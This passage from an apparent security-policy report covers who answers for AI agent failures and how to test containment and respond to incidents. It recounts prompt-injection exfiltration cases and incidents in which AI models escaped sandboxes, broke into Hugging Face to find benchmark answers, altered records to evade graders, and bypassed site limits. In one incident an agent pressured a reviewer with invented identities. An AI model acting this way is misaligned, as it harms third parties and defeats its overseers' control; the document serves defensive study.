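In the framework's main example, the customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data, four parties answer for different parts of the leak:

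- The model provider answers for how easily the base model follows injected instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for keeping each customer's processes separate.
- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and the data controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could use, and having a plan for incidents.

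This list is a better starting point for an investigation than asking whose fault the leak was, because it gives investigators a specific control to examine for each party. But it omits the supplier of the software that runs the loop, even though the chatbot reached the data through a tool. It also doesn't rank the four failures, though the developer's data controls could have prevented this leak on their own.

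Another gap concerns the text the agent retrieves, which is how indirect prompt injection gets in. The framework's table of who is responsible for each kind of text in the prompt lists retrieved documents on a managed platform as "Shared".

### Controls that overlap on purpose

Good security often uses several controls against the same harm. A refund may have to clear a limit check at the gateway, a check against the order records and a clerk's approval. If only one party is accountable for preventing wrongful refunds, the people who run the other controls could have little reason to maintain them. Making all of them jointly accountable is no better, because each can rely on the others.

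If two independent checks each miss 10% of wrongful refunds, together they miss 1%. But if each team relaxes because the other check exists, and each check starts to miss 40%, together they miss 16%. That is worse for the shop than having one well-maintained check that misses 10%.

CoSAI's rule therefore works for individual controls. The platform provider can answer for keeping the gateway's limit in force, the shop's software team for the order check, and the customer-service manager for the approvals. No team should be able to excuse a failed control by pointing to another control. Somebody also has to answer for whether the three controls together keep losses acceptable, which isn't part of any one team's job.

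The framework's treatment of the most independent agents departs from its own rule. It defines six levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, the user or organisation answers for what the agent does, and at the middle two the developer does. At the top two, the agent platform "assumes shared accountability" with the developer. Those agents act with the least human review, so disputes about them are likely to be the hardest to settle. For the highest level, CoSAI advises organisations to get the platform's accountability written into the contract.

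### An owner who cannot delegate

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its responsibility model for agents on 22 June 2026. The model builds on the group's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures. Version 1.1 of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and 13 of its controls concern the security of AI models.

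The matrix, designed for AI services in general, divides those objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The agent model maps the assignments onto ten layers of an agent system to find gaps that arise when agents keep memories, delegate to sub-agents or use other companies' tools.

Its main addition is the Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does. It also traces accountability through chains of sub-agents. If the support agent asks a sub-agent to find a parcel and the sub-agent leaks an address, the owner can't blame the sub-agent or its supplier.

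CoSAI's rule leaves a gap, which the Agent Owner fills by answering for the combined effect of all the controls. However, suppliers may treat the owner's accountability as a reason to do less. When Radware found the flaw in Deep Research, for example, only OpenAI could fix it. An owner in that position needs the right to be warned promptly and the power to switch the agent off, because otherwise the title only determines who gets the blame.

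### What industry and governments recommend

In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides the work differently. It asks model developers to anticipate how people will use their models and to keep defending against prompt injection. It expects deployers to provide sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide how much to trust an agent with. Outside parties such as merchants may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

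The brief lists tool and harness suppliers as a separate group but gives them no specific duty, whereas CoSAI gives agent platforms the primary duty for tool safety and makes them responsible for sandboxing. The Forum represents companies that develop models, so it has an interest in a division that leaves most containment to deployers. Its advice fits a bank that runs agents on its own servers, but it fits a small shop much less well because the shop can't build a sandbox and has to rely on the one it rents.

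On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance published with five other cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

One of its scenarios is close to the shop's case. An organisation whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts adds another company's scheduling component. It doesn't properly review what the component may do, and it grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check, and then reaches the agents that handle billing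 and refunds.

The scenario covers the organisation's choices but little of what the component's supplier should have done. That suits guidance for organisations adopting agents, since they can act on it immediately. But a supplier could also prevent part of this attack for every customer by making its component work with fewer permissions.

### What NIST has published since its consultation

NIST has published several related documents since its consultation on securing agents closed in March 2026. Those from October onwards use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September requires US agencies to do so.

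The guidance most likely to help divide responsibility between platform and application is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the government's main catalogue of security controls to AI, with one version for single agents and another for groups of agents. Neither had a public draft as of 20 October. The catalogue already separates controls that a system inherits from its platform, controls the system must implement itself, and controls that combine the two. An agent version could assign each control to one of these categories.

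In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and said they may also apply to deployers. The practices include using strict allowlists, routing network access through a monitored gateway, and expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in how people have set up their systems.

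The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. This partly addresses Anthropic's complaint that the existing definition of a security incident doesn't fit an agent using access somebody gave it. Actions that result from prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. The shop usually won't know at first whether an attacker caused a strange refund, so the same team should handle both kinds of incident.

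NIST has also started work on agent identity and shared vocabulary. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. Shared terms would make contracts easier to write, but companies still have to decide between themselves who does what.

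### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It gives duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of the demanding duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases to December 2027 or later, so a company in one of those fields needs to check which date applies.

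A shop's support agent is not normally high-risk, though customers must be told they are dealing with an AI. A company that turns a general agent into a high-risk system, for example by using it to screen job applicants, can take on the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with most suppliers of tools and components, setting out the information and technical access they will give it.

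The AI Act punishes violations with fines, which don't compensate the people harmed. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design them securely, check third-party components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. Since September 2026 they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties start in December 2027. A coding agent that people install on their laptops probably counts as a product. A service that runs entirely in the cloud generally doesn't, unless a product needs it to work.

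The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and no contract can exclude liability to the injured person.

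The directive covers much less of the damage agents typically cause than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A family whose photographs were wiped by a home assistant may have a claim, but PocketOS, the car-rental software firm that lost its production database, would not. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, so the directive would not cover the shop's improper refunds or its customers' leaked addresses.

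Customers whose data leaked would rely on data protection law instead. They can claim against the shop, which decides how their data is used, unless the shop can prove it was in no way responsible. They can also claim against the platform provider if it broke its own duties or went against the shop's lawful instructions.

### American contract and negligence law

Software can make a binding contract in the United States even if no person reviewed it. Every state except New York has adopted a uniform law that explicitly recognizes such contracts, and New York has similar rules. If OpenAI's hypothetical invoice agent renews a software subscription, the company that deployed the agent may well owe the money.

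A company may not be bound by everything its chatbot agrees to. CoSAI describes a customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. A court would be unlikely to enforce that deal, because the law generally doesn't let people take advantage of an offer they know to be a mistake. A believable error is riskier for the company. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer the wrong rule for bereavement fares, and a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay $812.02. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

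Canadian rulings don't bind American courts, but California has adopted the same principle. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

Negligence depends on whether a party took reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose it costs $10,000 to limit the support agent to one customer's record, and without the limit there is a 2% chance of a leak costing $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so leaving out the limit looks careless. In practice, nobody can estimate the chance of a leak with much confidence.

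Following common practice is not always a defence either, since courts have found whole industries too slow to adopt a precaution. Published guidance may matter more. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect even a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases. The October practices could already make it harder for a company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent exploiting a badly configured system.

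A business that has lost only money often can't sue its supplier for negligence. Many states limit such claims and leave the parties to rely on their contract, so the wording of the supplier's terms can determine who bears the loss.

### What vendors' terms say

Vendors' standard terms put most of the loss on the customer. The examples here are from terms in force in 2025, and vendors revise them often.

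AWS's terms for AI services made customers responsible for decisions and actions based on their use of those services. AWS's general customer agreement limited its liability to what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's commercial terms set a similar limit. OpenAI's terms for individual users limited its liability to what the user had paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was greater.

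If the shop pays its platform provider $60,000 a year and a leak costs $1 million, a limit of this kind leaves the shop with at least $940,000 of the loss, even if the provider was at fault. The limit also gives the provider less reason to prevent the leak.

Vendors can accept more risk when it helps them sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. A large customer might be able to negotiate similar protection against isolation failures, which are within the platform's control. A small shop probably can't, but it can more easily protect itself by giving the agent less access.

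### When a vendor says the product works as intended

Terms and responsibility tables depend on the parties agreeing about what went wrong. Security researchers complain that vendors describe flaws in agents as user error or intended behaviour, which makes the customer responsible for them. The dispute over how MCP starts local servers is one example.

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, who writes the Embrace The Red blog, reported that hidden instructions could make Claude's code-running feature upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. Data later left Claude Cowork by the same route. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as out of scope, treating it as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Its documentation had already warned about data leaks and advised users to watch what Claude was doing.

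Within days Anthropic told Rehberger that leaks of this kind were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process. But the route stayed open, and in January 2026 PromptArmor showed that it also worked in Cowork, which Anthropic had just launched.

Vendors have a reasonable argument in some of these disputes. An agent that can delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, and a vendor that treated every such case as a flaw would have to remove the feature. A fair test is whether the customer had a practical way to prevent the harm while using the product for its advertised purpose. In Rehberger's case, users could turn off network access altogether, but then Claude couldn't download the software packages it needed for some tasks. They couldn't make Anthropic's API accept only their own account, so the narrow fix had to come from Anthropic.

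A contract can reduce these arguments by listing outcomes that count as defects whatever their cause. For example, it could define any transfer of data to a destination the customer hasn't permitted as a platform defect. Even this wording isn't specific enough to cover the Cowork leak, in which data went to the wrong account at a permitted destination.

### A responsibility table for the support agent

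Suppose a software firm builds the shop's support agent on a cloud platform, using another company's model. The agent reads customer records, issues refunds through the shop's refund service and checks deliveries through the parcel carrier's tracking tool. The shop makes its head of customer service the Agent Owner. The table lists one accountable party for each control.

| Control | Accountable | Who supports it | Evidence to ask for |
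|---|---|---|---|
| The model resists injected instructions | Model provider | The developer chooses the model | Results against attackers who adapt |
| Other companies' agents cannot reach the shop's | Platform provider | None | An independent audit report |
| The network filter works | Platform provider | The developer reports problems | A log of refused connections |
| The list of permitted destinations and accounts is right | Developer | The shop approves changes | The current list, with a reason for each entry |
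| Each session carries the right customer's identity | Developer | The shop's login system | The code that sets it |
| The database releases only that customer's record | Shop's database team | The developer requests the access | The database's permission settings |
| No order gets more than its price in refunds | Shop's refund team | The platform's gateway applies a $500 limit | The rule in the refund service |
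| A clerk judges each refund over $100 | Customer-service manager | The developer prepares the request | Approval records and time spent |
| The tracking token can only read deliveries | Parcel carrier | The developer asks for the narrowest token | The carrier's list of permissions |
| The agent accepts only a date and a status from the tracking tool | Developer | The carrier gives notice of changes | The format check |
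| Someone can stop the agent at any hour | Agent Owner | The platform provides the switch | The rota and contact details |
| The controls together keep the possible loss acceptable | Agent Owner | Everyone above | The current damage estimate |

The filter and its list have separate rows because different companies control them. The developer is responsible if data goes to a destination that should never have been listed, and the platform provider is responsible if it goes to an unlisted one. The developer is also responsible if data goes to the wrong account at a permitted destination, provided the platform has a filter that can check accounts. If it doesn't, the Agent Owner has to decide whether to remove the destination or accept the risk.

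A row can become wrong when the model provider replaces the model or the carrier adds a function to its tool. The developer should be responsible for reviewing the affected rows before the agent uses the new version, which is possible only if the supplier gives notice of the change.

The table binds an outside company only once the same duties appear in that company's contract. The shop can write them into its agreement with the software firm, but it will probably have to accept the standard terms of the platform, the model provider and perhaps the carrier. If those terms leave out a duty that the table assigns, the Agent Owner should record that the shop bears any resulting loss, and reconsider how much access the agent needs.

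## Testing the containment and responding when it fails

Someone has to test that the controls work, even when a responsibility table lists who should maintain each one. The most useful test is to act as an attacker who has already taken over the agent and try everything the agent shouldn't be able to do.

A company can believe for months that its test environment is isolated when it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment would have revealed the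 mistake in seconds.

### Attacking from inside the agent's environment

The tester should begin with a script that runs where the agent runs and uses the agent's credentials, but leaves out the model. A model might refuse to attempt something harmful, and the tester would then not learn whether anything else would have stopped it. The test also needs a copy of the system with made-up customers and money, so that a successful attack does no damage. For the shop's support agent, the script could try five things:

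1. **Files.** Read, change and delete each file that should be out of reach, including stored passwords, the harness's settings and the logs.
2. **Destinations.** Contact an unlisted site, an internal server, and a permitted site using a stranger's account. Repeat this through every tool, because some filters cover only the shell.
3. **Tools.** Request another customer's record, a refund of $501, and a second refund for the same order in a new session.
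4. **Marked data.** Add an invented customer with a unique email address to the database, try to send the record out, and look for the address in the outgoing traffic and on the receiving server.
5. **Tokens.** Revoke the session's token while the script is using it, and time how long requests keep succeeding. Do the same for tokens passed to sub-agents.

Each test step should include something the agent is allowed to do. If a permitted site fails to load along with the blocked one, the network may be down, and the test hasn't shown that the filter works.

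Searching for marked data can miss data that an agent encoded before sending. The prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise included instructions for Claude to do this. A fake credential can still raise an alarm when somebody tries to use it, regardless of how it left the system. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems.

The token test may also show that a revoked token keeps working until it expires. This happens because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. In that case, the shop needs short token lifetimes or a way to block the session at the gateway.

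A script tests only the attacks its author thought of. A capable model told to break out may find other routes, and OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. The company warns that security gaps often appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, so the shop should rerun the script after every change to a tool, permission or setting. When the shop switches to a new model, it should also run a new round of attacks using a model at least as capable as the new one, because the new model may find routes that the old one missed, even though what the script can reach hasn't changed.

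### Who can run each test

| What to test | Who can test it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One company's agent can't reach another's | Platform provider | A customer can't safely or lawfully attack its neighbours |
| Code can't escape to the host | Platform provider | Only the provider can inspect the host afterwards |
| Tools on the provider's servers don't leak data | Platform provider | Their traffic never crosses the customer's network |
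| The stop switch ends every copy of the agent | Platform provider | Only the provider can list everything that is running |
| A session opens only the right customer's record | Application developer | The test depends on how the application identifies customers |
| The filter rejects strangers' accounts at permitted sites | Application developer | The developer knows which accounts the agent should use |
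| A forged approval doesn't release a refund | Application developer, with the refund team | The check belongs to this application |

The shop can't run the platform provider's tests, but it can ask for the results, the test date and the exact product tested. Its own staff should test revoking the credentials for the database and the refund service, because they issue those credentials. They should also practise using the stop switch outside office hours.

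A company needs logs that show when a control has failed, as well as tests, because containment can fail even after passing every test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

### What to log

For each tool call, the shop should record the time, the session, the customer, the versions of the model and harness, the full parameters, the result and the rule that allowed the call. For network traffic, it should record the account as well as the address, because data can go to a stranger's account at a permitted site. It should also keep the text the agent read before the call.

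Suppose the log contains two $60 refunds, both to the customer's own card and both within the limits. The agent issued one because the carrier had lost the parcel, and the other because it had read an attachment with hidden instructions to issue a refund. The gateway recorded both as successful, authorised calls because the agent had permission to make them. An investigator can tell them apart only by looking at what the agent had read.

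The agent must not be able to edit the log. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that an automated grader wouldn't detect cheating. It observed attempts to alter records of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. The shop's gateway should write the log and send each entry straight to storage that the agent's credentials can't open.

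Old logs can reveal past incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did, and found three of its four incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, where Anthropic later found the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have had no record of the January incident.

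Full logs contain customers' messages, so the shop has to restrict who can read the logs and decide when to delete them. A company that uses AI agents to search its logs also exposes those agents to whatever an attacker wrote there, so the agents should only be able to search and report.

### When isolation blocks the security team

Many companies monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do on each machine and flags suspicious behaviour. Claude Cowork's virtual machine protects the laptop from the agent, but it also prevents EDR on the laptop from inspecting what the agent does. EDR detects the virtual machine only as a single process, so the security team can't see the activity inside it.

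Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If a company collects the logs once an hour, a hijacked agent could work for almost an hour before anyone could notice.

A gateway and a network proxy at the boundary of the virtual machine can report every tool call and connection as it happens, without access to the inside. A sensor inside the machine is riskier, because an agent that gained full control of the machine could switch it off, and the sensor's connection to the outside would be another possible way out. However, the gateway and proxy don't record what the agent does to files in its own workspace, so a company that needs that information should use a sensor as well as monitoring at the boundary.

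In a product such as Cowork, the platform provider has to build these features, because the customer can't change the virtual machine. A company whose rules require live monitoring should therefore check for it before buying.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off safeguards that its public products use.

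The isolation was meant to give each run a usable computer without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages from an internal service instead of contacting outside sites. The models got around this isolation, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
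|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it needn't be stopped |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised the package service, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
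| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face didn't know which model it used or who was running it. The company had already closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

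The companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by matching credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account where the agents had put the files. The companies had to combine their evidence to make the link, because Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but only OpenAI knew where its agents had been. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement the following day.

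OpenAI trained the models, built the sandbox and chose to run the test, so it was responsible for the isolation in each of these roles. Others could have prevented part of the damage. The package software had flaws its maker didn't know about, Hugging Face's data-processing system could be made to run code from a dataset, and some Hugging Face users had left credentials on the public web. But Hugging Face had no say in the test, and only OpenAI received warnings early enough to prevent the intrusion.

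During its response, Hugging Face also tried to use hosted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

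OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) lists the changes the company made. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, applies two separate layers of network isolation, and is restricting or replacing shared services that could let agents escape. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

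OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Staff received a relevant alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the better monitors.

### Unauthorised actions on real websites

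On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. The reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

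AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from the sandbox. It acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered this choice quickly enough as models improved. The alert came three days after the behaviour began, and it came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise while it ran. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now adding such a monitor and will require a reason each time it gives agents internet access.

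In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal effect. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

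Anthropic also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes the evaluations less realistic, since testers have to build copies of the sites they want to use. The suspension doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, which the October report also examined.

A less drastic control automatically detects and stops escape attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models probing their test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It works best in addition to a network block.

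### What tests with reduced safeguards show

These tests can show what a model is capable of and whether the isolation holds when everything else has failed. If a sandbox contains a strong model with its safeguards off, the product's owner has good reason to expect it to contain the same model in the product. If the sandbox fails, the owner knows that the product's safety depends on the remaining safeguards.

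The tests can't show how often a deployed product will misbehave. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%). AISI had switched off the filters against hacking, and mistakes in some of its instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. Few customers would use the model under such conditions.

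After its incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on one benchmark, ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and harness from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Ordinary work rarely resembles ExploitGym, so the reduction could be larger or smaller in other settings.

Deployed products also face dangers that these tests left out. The shop's agent handles real customers' records and reads messages from people who may be trying to hijack it. The shop therefore needs to test the agent itself, with its normal tools and guardrails, as well as run the test script that doesn't use a model.

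### Who acts first

Whoever can cut off the agent's access soonest should do so without waiting to learn the cause. At the shop, this is usually the person on call for the Agent Owner, who uses the platform's stop switch. If the parcel carrier notices strange requests first, it can block the agent's tracking token before calling the shop.

1. **Stop the agent.** On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Even a 30-minute limit may be too slow for the shop. At one record per second, a hijacked agent could copy 1,800 records in that time, so a strong sign of a leak should stop it automatically. The platform provider should freeze the sandbox instead of deleting it, and look for other copies. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work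 with the models involved, then found another version running on 29 July.

2. **Revoke the tokens.** The shop's database and refund teams should do this at the same time as the stop, since a stolen token works without the agent. They should replace every credential the agent could have read and remove any accounts it created. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. Agents in a later run had also regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

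3. **Preserve the logs.** The platform provider should copy the sandbox and network records before rebuilding anything, while the developer saves the harness's logs and the shop saves its order and refund records. Everyone should switch off automatic deletion. The files OpenAI preserved from the outside storage account were what allowed it to identify its own models as the source.

4. **Notify others.** The Agent Owner should first tell the organisations that can still limit the damage, such as a tool provider whose credentials leaked, and then the customers and authorities that the law or a contract requires. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site. The first notice doesn't have to explain everything. Hugging Face published what it knew on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch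 the next day.
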